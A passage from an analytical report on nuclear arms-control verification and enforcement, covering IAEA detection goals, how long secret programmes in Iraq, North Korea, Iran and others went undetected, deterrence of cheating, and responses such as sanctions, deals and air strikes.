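New START also barred each side from interfering with the satellites or hiding weapons from them. That ban lapsed with the treaty. A similar clause in the 1974 treaty on the size of underground nuclear tests is still in force, but it covers only the monitoring of that treaty. The test ban's worldwide sensor network, designed to have 337 facilities, would also detect a sizeable explosion.

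Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia must give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so. The notices reduce the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack, but they don't show how many warheads either side has.

Negotiators discussed keeping New START's limits informally as the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that press reports did not say whether the arrangement would include verification. By August 2026 there was no arms-control dialogue, according to a source who spoke to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, a Russian state media report, said that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce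 nuclear risks. That could mean little more than better hotlines.

Restoring inspections would take people as well as a treaty. According to Arms Control Today's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026), governments need trained staff, working routines and professional relationships before they can negotiate. No American inspector has counted the warheads on a Russian missile since early 2020, and some of those who knew how to do it have presumably retired.

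## How long hidden programmes went undetected

Discovering a violation helps most when it leaves other governments enough time to stop the state from getting the weapon. The test of timely detection is

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it decides to break the rules. If a state needs a year to build a bomb and inspectors notice after three months, other governments have nine months to act. If it needs only a month, there may be too little time for a Security Council vote, let alone for sanctions to work, even if inspectors notice on the first day.

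### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The standard safeguards agreement for NPT members commits the IAEA to "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency bases its detection goals on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

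| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

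The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition. The conversion times describe a worst case, in which the state has already built secret plants to process the material, rehearsed with dummy parts and tested everything in the bomb except the nuclear core. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA may allow itself more time for detection where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material.

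In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash programme, Project 601, to extract highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. According to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, this could have yielded about 25 kilograms, enough for one low-yield bomb by the end of 1991. That is some 16 months, much longer than the worst case of one to three months in the table for used fuel. But Thome (1992), a former senior safeguards official, recalled that inspectors visited Iraq's reactors only twice a year. A state as well prepared as the IAEA assumes could have finished the work between two visits.

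Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the goals would not ensure timely detection even if the IAEA met them. The one-month goal is at least three times as long as the estimated 7 to 10 days a state would need to shape plutonium metal into weapon parts. He thought that estimate realistic because the United States made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even immediate detection would not leave enough time for the IAEA's staff to report to their board and for the board to alert the Security Council. He also proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their present size.

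His objection to the deadlines is hard to answer for a state that holds a stock of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Most countries hold little or none of either, but Iran has a stock of highly enriched uranium. Its uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The goal is to detect any diversion of such material within one month. If the stock is still at the sites bombed in June 2025, inspectors have not checked it for almost 18 months.

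These goals do not cover secret plants, which somebody first has to notice.

### What exposed each programme

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq then began enriching uranium at undeclared sites. In March 1990 British customs officers seized nuclear detonator parts bound for Baghdad, but the scale of the programme emerged only after the Gulf War. An Iraqi engineer who fled in 1991 described a large set of calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium in the 1940s. American analysts had discounted the possibility because calutrons were slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Inspectors with new powers from the Security Council then found the plants, which Iraq had left out of its first declaration. *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program* estimated that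 the calutron plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

American satellites provided the first evidence in North Korea's case, and by April 1984 the CIA had warned that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon could produce plutonium for weapons. When North Korea joined the NPT the next year, the CIA took this as a sign of peaceful intent. Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, adds in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the IAEA then sent North Korea the wrong documents for its safeguards agreement and gave it another 18 months to sign. Inspectors did not arrive until May 1992.

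North Korea told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors checked this by dating residues from the plant. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel also removes the americium and so resets the clock. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

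2^(*t*/14.35) − 1

or 5% after one year and 16% after three. The residues came from three operations between 1989 and 1991. Peh and Park report that IAEA officials put the likely total at 7 to 14 kilograms, about one or two significant quantities. American satellite pictures also showed camouflaged waste stores nearby. North Korea refused to let inspectors into them, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

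North Korea's 1994 deal with Washington froze its plutonium plants but confined inspectors almost entirely to Yongbyon, so they could not look for its separate uranium programme. The US Department of Energy was reporting on that programme by 1999, and in October 2002 a North Korean official acknowledged it in ambiguous terms. A later enrichment plant went unnoticed until North Korea showed it to a visiting Stanford professor, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

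American officials had suspected an Iranian nuclear weapons effort since about 1992, but an opposition group revealed the secret sites at Natanz and Arak in August 2002. Inspectors visited the following year, and Iran admitted that its enrichment work dated from 1985. The inspectors took much longer to judge Iran's research on warheads. The Congressional Research Service notes that the IAEA's director general still called this the "one remaining major" issue in June 2008. The agency did not reach its conclusions until 2015.

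Libya admitted to its hidden programme in December 2003. By then American and British spies had penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied Libya's centrifuges. Western governments had also just intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Israeli intelligence identified Syria's hidden reactor and told the Americans, who had missed it. Inspectors reached the site in 2008, the year after Israel bombed it, and found particles of processed uranium.

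South Korea has two entries in the table below. One is for its weapons effort, which the United States learned of in 1974, before South Korea joined the NPT. The other is for its undeclared laboratory experiments, which became known in 2004, when it was preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. IAEA samples had already shown suspicious traces in the late 1990s.

No government is known to have suspected Romania's plutonium experiment. Inspectors confirmed it only after the government that replaced Ceaușescu voluntarily reported it, according to a 1992 United Nations document.

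### The intervals

The table gives these dates alongside those for the Soviet biological programme, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile. A prohibited act counts only from the date the treaty bound the state. The last date is that of an inspectors' finding or an admission by the state. Where there was neither, it is the date of the first official public account. Several of the earliest dates are approximate.

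| Case | First prohibited act | First credible suspicion | Finding or admission | Years to suspicion / finding | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, weapons effort | 1975 | 1974 | 1978 | 0 / 3 | American intelligence |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | By 1989 | 1993 | 0 / 4 | Satellites, then inspection |
| Russia, 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | 3 / 6 | American intelligence |
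| Romania, plutonium | 1985 | None known | 1992 | – / 7 | Confession by a new government |
| Soviet Union, radar | About 1980 | 1983 | 1989 | 3 / 9 | Satellites, then confession |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1990 | 1991 | 8 / 9 | War, defectors, inspection |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | About 2007 | 2011 | 6 / 10 | Israeli intelligence |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1975 | 1980 | 1992 | 5 / 17 | An accident, defectors, confession |
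| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | About 1992 | 2003 | 7 / 18 | Dissidents, then inspection |
| Libya, undeclared nuclear work | About 1982 | About 2000 | 2003 | 18 / 21 | Intelligence, then confession |
| South Korea, experiments | 1982 | About 1998 | 2004 | 16 / 22 | Inspection, then confession |

The median time from a state's first violation to a finding against it is nine years, with a range of three to 22. Governments or inspectors usually suspected something earlier. The median time to suspicion is six years, with a range of zero to 18. This counts Romania as seven years because it confessed before anyone suspected it. Inspectors played a large part in first exposing only two of the eight nuclear cases, North Korea's plutonium and South Korea's experiments.

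Detection after nine years is not timely if the state can build the weapon sooner. But only one of the seven NPT violators acquired a bomb, partly because building one from nothing takes so long. After about nine years of secret enrichment, Iraq still needed another year or two, so its programme was exposed in time, as a result of the war it had started over Kuwait. The Soviet biological programme could not have been detected in time, because the Soviet Union already had the weapons when the treaty took effect.

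The median is probably too low because it leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered. If five more are still hidden and each takes at least 18 years to find, the median for all 16 would be 17.5 years, almost twice the figure for the known cases. Recent programmes are especially likely to be missing, since one that began in 2015 could appear in the table only if somebody had found it within 11 years.

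The start dates also change as archives open and researchers revise their definitions. NTI dates Iraq's weapons programme to the early 1970s, which would lengthen its interval to about 20 years. Counting North Korea from the year it joined the NPT gives eight years instead of four. Counting Iran from its first undeclared import of uranium in 1991 gives 12 instead of 18. Making all three changes raises the overall median only from nine years to ten. Ending each interval at the first public accusation by a government, even without proof, lowers the median to seven. The typical delay for discovered programmes is therefore fairly stable, but the figures for individual countries depend more on which dates are used.

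### Have stronger inspections done better?

Most of the long delays occurred under weak inspections or none. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared successive systems for verifying nuclear agreements and found no known major failure in the strongest: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the monitoring of the INF and the two START treaties, and the worldwide sensor network for nuclear tests. Ordinary NPT safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including those in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

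The table fits this conclusion, but states have hardly tested the stronger safeguards. Baker knew of only one state, Iran, that had pursued nuclear weapons while applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors there followed up tips and found the uranium traces at undeclared sites. One success in one attempt is very little evidence, since a system that misses 95% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching the first. If the traces come from work done before 2003, as Western officials suspect, inspectors found them more than 15 years later, which is little evidence of how quickly they would find a new programme.

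Because the protocol is voluntary, its good record may partly reflect which states chose to join. The IAEA reached its stronger conclusion for only 75 of the 137 states that had the protocol in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Baker also writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded site. Iraq's Project 601 is at least a partial exception, because Iraq ordered its scientists to do this, but the war interrupted them.

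Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring of the INF Treaty was adequate. After the first flight test of the 9M729, the United States took about three years to suspect the missile and six to accuse Russia publicly. That was not quick, but the accusation came at least two years before Russia deployed the missile, so the larger failure was in the response. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, seven years before the first flight test, so the case mainly shows how well satellites and spies can detect a violation.

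Nobody has discovered a new secret nuclear plant in a state that applies the protocol since 2023, so nothing has clearly refuted Baker's conclusion. But the strongest verification systems now cover less, because Iran no longer applies the protocol and New START has expired. Even with a perfect record, a system may be of little use if it no longer operates in the countries of most concern.

### Exposure as a measure of success

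Peh and Park would judge the NPT by whether it exposes violators, since neither the treaty nor the IAEA has the power to punish them. By that standard, North Korea was a success up to 2003, because inspectors proved its declaration false and gave other governments a basis for acting. Iraq before 1991 was a failure, because inspectors noticed nothing.

By this standard, inspectors' record with the seven NPT violators is mixed. They were the first to prove a violation only in North Korea, with help from American satellites and laboratories. In five other cases (Iran, Iraq, Libya, Romania and Syria), they confirmed or documented what a war, another government, dissidents or the state itself had revealed. They had no comparable part in exposing South Korea's weapons effort. Peh and Park count Syria as a case the IAEA detected by its own means, through samples it took in 2008. That is generous,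 since Israel had already bombed the site and the United States had publicly identified it as a reactor.

Confirmation is still valuable. When the Security Council called on North Korea to comply in 1993, it could rely on the IAEA's finding instead of asking its members to trust American intelligence, which is sometimes wrong. In 1998 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged an underground complex at Kumchang-ri to be a secret copy of the Yongbyon plutonium plants. The next year, North Korea let American inspectors in, in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. They found no reactor or plutonium plant and concluded that the site was unsuitable for either, as Froscher recounts.

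The standard does not account for how long detection takes. North Korea had separated its plutonium by 1991, a year before inspectors arrived, and by late 1993 American intelligence thought it more likely than not that the country already had a bomb or two. Exposing the programme in 1993 took detective work, but it may well have come too late to prevent a first weapon. Peh and Park offer detection as one measure among several, and it is most useful alongside the intervals in the table.

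### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site in the western desert. China denies it. If the charge is true, the public didn't learn of the test for more than five years. Data from the test ban treaty's sensor network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody has independently confirmed the accusation.

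Seismologists can usually tell a large explosion from an earthquake by comparing the compression waves with the sideways waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compression waves, whereas rock slipping along a fault produces stronger sideways waves. When the signal is very weak, background noise can drown out one or both, and seismologists then can't tell whether the tremor might be a small earthquake, a chemical explosion or a nuclear test.

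With a lower alarm threshold, monitors would detect smaller tests but also wrongly accuse more states. The IAEA faces the same choice when accounting for nuclear material, and usually sets its statistical checks to wrongly indicate missing material no more than 5% of the time.

Weak evidence also changes people's views only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal like the one from 2020 is twice as likely if China conducted a test as if it did not. Someone who had thought a test 50% likely should raise that to 67%, while someone who had thought it 10% likely should raise it only to 18%. They still disagree, though both have reasoned correctly from the same data. Washington may also have secret intelligence that justifies more confidence, but other governments cannot check it.

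An inspection soon after the 2020 tremor might have shown whether it was a nuclear explosion, because even a small one can leave radioactive traces and a cavity underground. But the test ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary monitoring at their test sites in the meantime. This would help to identify future tremors, but it is probably too late to explain the one in 2020.

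## What happens after a violation is found

In January 1961, while Washington was debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" He thought the debate had missed half the problem, because a government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

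Iklé had worked through the possible reactions in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. The injured country could take what he called restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty. But a country that expects nothing worse has little to lose by cheating. Punitive measures, such as a large arms build-up, leave the violator worse off than before. They also cost the punishing country money and may speed up an arms race, so the threat of them deters a rival only if it believes that country will accept both.

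### When cheating pays

A simple condition captures most of his argument. Cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *e* × *C*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *e* is the chance of punishment once others have detected the violation, *G* is the gain from undetected cheating and *C* is the cost of the punishment. Suppose that *G* is 10 and *C* is 40. If punishment is certain, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter cheating. If punishment follows only a quarter of the time, it must exceed 50%. With purely restorative measures, *C* is zero and cheating pays unless detection is certain.

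The condition assumes that a state loses its gain as soon as others detect the violation. In practice, the state may keep the weapon unless somebody takes it away. If only punishment removes the gain, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that punishment follows (*p* × *e*) must exceed 20%. If punishment follows a quarter of detections, the chance of detection must exceed 80%.

The deterrence calculation also assumes that compliant states won't be punished. Suppose cheating has an expected gain of 4 and punishment means a loss of 40. If the chance of detection is 60% and punishment follows a quarter of the time, a state that cheats has a 15% chance of being punished. Its expected loss is 6, so it should comply. But if a compliant state has a 10% chance of the same punishment, its expected loss is already 4. Cheating adds only 2 to that loss, which is less than the gain of 4, so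 the state does better by cheating.

The numbers also omit timing and politics. A leader may care more about surviving this year than about sanctions in five years, and those sanctions may hurt the population more than the leader. Threats can also raise *G*, because a frightened government gains more from having a bomb.

### What other governments can do

The UN Security Council can order a violator to comply, impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the measure. Governments can also impose their own sanctions, attack the violator or negotiate a rollback, in which it gives up its programme in return for concessions.

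Rivals can match the violation, as the United States did when it withheld its New START data after Russia stopped sharing its own. This is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. But most members of the nuclear, chemical and biological bans cannot lawfully respond to a forbidden weapon by acquiring one themselves.

Governments often do very little after a violation is found. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened. Weak evidence also gives reluctant governments an excuse not to act. American allies had learned to distrust Washington's claims after the "yellow rain" affair, but Roberts adds that some also found it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

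### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq received the harshest treatment of any violator because it had also invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The sanctions imposed after the invasion would stay until it complied. The nuclear programme ended that year, but Iraq hid its biological programme until 1995 and kept obstructing inspectors.

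In January 1993 American missiles hit a factory at Zaafaraniyah linked to uranium enrichment. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the raid significantly curtailed Iraq's enrichment work, but there was probably little of that work left by then.

Support for the sanctions faded. Of the Council's permanent members, only the United States and Britain kept demanding full compliance. In December 1998 the two countries bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox to damage its weapons programmes. According to Fuhrmann, they apparently hit only one site relevant to nuclear weapons, a plant with machine tools for making centrifuges. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

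Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, but the United States and Britain invaded four months later. Enforcement had ended Iraq's nuclear programme within months of its exposure, but outsiders were not sure of this until another 12 years and an invasion had passed. By then Iraq had been punished as if it had never disarmed, which is the problem with the 10% chance in the example above.

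### North Korea from the Agreed Framework to its first test

After the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993, the Clinton administration prepared for both sanctions and war. Its defence secretary, William Perry, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the nuclear programme. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to change North Korean minds.

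The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. It also halted construction of two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished. In late 2002, after the dispute over North Korea's secret uranium work, the United States stopped the oil deliveries and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

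The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action. It imposed its first broad sanctions only after the nuclear test of October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA board found North Korea in noncompliance in 1993. The 1994 Agreed Framework failed to prevent a North Korean bomb, but it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for most of those years, which neither the Council nor the threat of war had done.

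### Libya's renunciation

Libya gave up its nuclear programme peacefully. It had been under American sanctions since the 1980s, and the UN Security Council added its own in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, not over the nuclear work. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their forbidden weapons. After secret talks, Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced them in December. Within about three months, American and British teams had removed the most sensitive nuclear equipment, and CSIS notes that the IAEA then oversaw Libya's compliance.

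Advocates of force credit the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to disarm, while advocates of diplomacy credit the prospect of an end to sanctions. The timing fits both explanations. Libya was also a weak test of either explanation, because it had bought a lot of equipment but got very little of it to work. After NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, North Korean officials cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

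### Israel's strikes of 1981 and 2007

Israel carried out both of its best-known raids before anyone had established a violation. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the IAEA was inspecting it. The agency's head condemned the attack. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret.

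Syria secretly built a reactor at al Kibar, and Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush refused, fearing "severe blowback" from an attack without warning on a sovereign country. Israel bombed the site itself in September 2007, before the reactor had started operating. Few leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action.

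### Iran from the 2015 deal to the wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran admitted its hidden enrichment work in 2003, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States and Europe followed with sanctions on Iran's oil and banks in 2012. Iran kept adding centrifuges throughout, and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and was enriching to 60% by 2021.

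On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined about a week later. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

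It is harder to say how long the attacks delayed Iran. Dawn's *US strikes failed to destroy Iran's nuclear sites, intelligence report says* (2025) reported that a preliminary American assessment put the setback at a few months. Before the attacks, American agencies had thought Iran would need three to six months to make a bomb. They later raised this to between nine months and a year, an increase of three to nine months, according to Middle East Eye (2026). The estimates start from a decision to build a weapon, so they do not shrink just because time passes. Almost 18 months have passed without a known Iranian bomb, which probably means that Iran has not made an all-out attempt.

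In early 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation offered to dilute its 60% enriched uranium and let inspectors back into the bombed sites if all sanctions ended, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Talks in February produced no agreement, and the United States and Israel attacked again on the 28th. They mostly hit conventional military targets, though Israel also hit several important nuclear sites, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The American estimate of nine months to a year did not change.

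The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged the strikes more favourably. Its analysis, described in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), found that they wrecked critical facilities and killed people central to making a weapon. The two assessments partly measure different things. Iran may find it harder to build a working bomb, but it has probably kept at least some of its enriched uranium, which is the slowest part to replace.

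Nobody outside Iran knows where all of that uranium is. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had told the agency before the war that it would move nuclear material if attacked. It then had eight days to empty its plant at Fordow before the United States bombed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that inspectors do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

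Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 to end the war. Iran agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision, and the United States promised to end all sanctions. They set an extendable 60-day deadline for negotiating a full agreement. Fighting resumed within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). By December Trump was casting doubt on the talks, according to the headline of the association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

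### Outcomes and delays

| Case | Finding or admission | Main responses | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Osirak | None | Israeli air strike, 1981 | Reactor destroyed; secret enrichment followed | None |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1991 | Inspections, sanctions, air strikes, invasion | Programme ended | Months to end it; 12 years to be sure |
| North Korea | 1993 | Deal in 1994, sanctions from 2006 | Plutonium frozen for eight years, then a bomb | 18 months to the deal; 13 years to the test |
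| Libya | 2003 | Older sanctions, secret talks | Programme dismantled | About three months |
| Syria, reactor | 2011 | Israeli air strike, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | Strike came four years before the finding |
| Iran | 2003 | Sanctions, deal in 2015, strikes in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb; uranium unaccounted for | 3 years to UN sanctions, 12 to the deal, 22 to the strikes |

### Sanctions that work before they start

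Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting a nuclear weapons programme. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on states seeking the bomb a credible threat. Governments that depended on American trade or protection then had a strong reason not to start a programme. Only isolated regimes, which sanctions could hurt least, went ahead. This would explain why sanctions look weak on the record of known violations. They did not stop Iran's enrichment, and the broad sanctions on North Korea came after it had the bomb.

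Suppose that 20 governments are considering building nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea when it threatens sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Imposed sanctions succeed in one of five cases (20%), but the policy of threatening and imposing sanctions stops 16 of the 20 governments (80%).

Miller tested the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have done so since. "A couple" is a little low, since Yugoslavia, Iran and Syria all started or restarted work after 1980. The decline is real, but the growth in NPT membership over the same years and the end of the Cold War could explain part of it.

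South Korea and Taiwan had already begun their programmes when the United States made them stop. Pressure can therefore end an existing programme if the state depends heavily enough on the country applying it. This fits Miller's reasoning, but it means his rule about ongoing programmes has exceptions.

### Which programmes get attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack when they expect the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

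A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the strongest signs. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated its coefficient in 2010 at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. That confirms the calculation, but a different set of cases might give a different answer.

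The case histories fit the finding about fear better than the finding about the risks of attacking. American officials decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military risks. Several times in the 1980s, India considered raiding Pakistan's enrichment plant but held back, partly because it feared condemnation. The effect of such risks may be hard to detect in the statistics because governments rarely plan seriously for an attack that is obviously too dangerous.

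None of this depends much on whether the target has broken a treaty. Iraq's reactor was under safeguards when Israel bombed it in 1981, and Pakistan had never joined the NPT. According to Fuhrmann, every state whose nuclear sites were attacked before it had a bomb was undemocratic. In the deterrence condition, *e* depends on who a state's enemies are and how much they fear it, as well as on what it has done.

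### Lessons from four attempts at enforcement

Koch, Scheber and Guthe wrote *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) for the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that later published Dodge's pessimistic history. The paper compares four attempts to enforce compliance: Germany under the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and North Korea from 1992 to 2009. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected.

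The most important factor may be how much each side cared. Germany, Iraq and North Korea generally wanted to cheat more than other governments wanted to stop them. Britain and France had tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles by 1927, and several members of the Security Council wanted normal trade with Iraq after a few years. The United States, in contrast, spent more than six years demanding that the Soviet Union remove its radar at Krasnoyarsk.

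Koch and colleagues concluded that the threat of military action may be the best way to get authoritarian governments, and states forced into an agreement, to comply. Their evidence from Iraq is mixed. They judged Desert Fox counterproductive, and although the 2003 invasion settled the question of compliance, they called its cost "enormous". They suggested that armed escorts for inspectors might work better after a war. They also advised governments to decide how they would respond to likely violations before signing a treaty, much as Iklé had.

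A study of four known violations found bilateral agreements easier to enforce than multilateral ones. But that finding rests on one success, and the United States failed to make Russia comply with the INF Treaty, which by then was bilateral in practice. The study answers the objection that its sample is skewed by arguing that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. The sample can help show how governments respond to violations, but not how often fear of a response prevents cheating.

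### Violators with powerful friends

Many states without nuclear weapons believe that the great powers punish their enemies and excuse their friends. Steven Miller sets out this complaint in *Nuclear Collisions*, written with Al-Assad and colleagues. The best example is Pakistan in the 1980s. The United States kept sending aid despite Pakistan's bomb programme because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan was not violating the NPT, but American law still called for sanctions.

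Powerful states can protect a violator most effectively in the Security Council. China did not want the Council to punish North Korea in 2003, Russia and China opposed action over Syria's reactor, and Russia shielded Syria over its chemical attacks. Iran had less protection, since Russia and China voted for four rounds of sanctions against it between 2006 and 2010, but they opposed the report to the Council in September 2026.

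An ally's veto in the UN Security Council cannot stop an enemy that is willing to act alone. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and neither Russia nor China defended Iran from attack in 2025 or 2026. North Korea was not attacked, but it could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital, from its own territory, and that artillery may have protected it as much as China did.

A powerful ally helps a violator only if it tolerates the violation. If it doesn't, it can be the strictest enforcer. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their survival, which gave Washington the power to end their nuclear weapons programmes quickly.

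### Does force end programmes or drive them underground?

Bombing a reactor has been followed by both the apparent end of a nuclear programme and the expansion of one. Syria is not known to have tried again after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, but this may also be because it had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq's secret effort became much larger than the reactor project it replaced. Saddam Hussein might have expanded the programme anyway, so the raid may have changed Iraq's method more than the size of its effort.

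Peacetime raids have usually delayed a programme, but not by much. Attacks during wars have done less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear plants escaped because the United States did not know they existed. Raids work best early, when a programme depends on one building that has not started operating, as Syria's did on the reactor at al Kibar. But the evidence of a threat and the legal case for an attack are also weakest at that stage.

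Iran's situation in 2025 was nearly the opposite. It had several sites, thousands of trained people and a movable stock of highly enriched uranium. The bombing destroyed machines that inspectors had been monitoring, and Iran responded by shutting the inspectors out of the damaged sites. Murphy reported that in the autumn quarter of 2026 the only place they inspected in Iran was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

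The attacks therefore added some months to Iran's breakout time but slowed detection. If Iran set up a small enrichment plant in a tunnel today, it could start with uranium already enriched most of the way to weapons grade, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing in time.

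## Lawful withdrawal and expiry

When governments punish a violation, they assume that the treaty still binds the violator. Within days of leaving the ABM Treaty in June 2002, the United States began building silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska. The same work would have broken the treaty a month earlier, but no count of violations includes it because the United States had already withdrawn.

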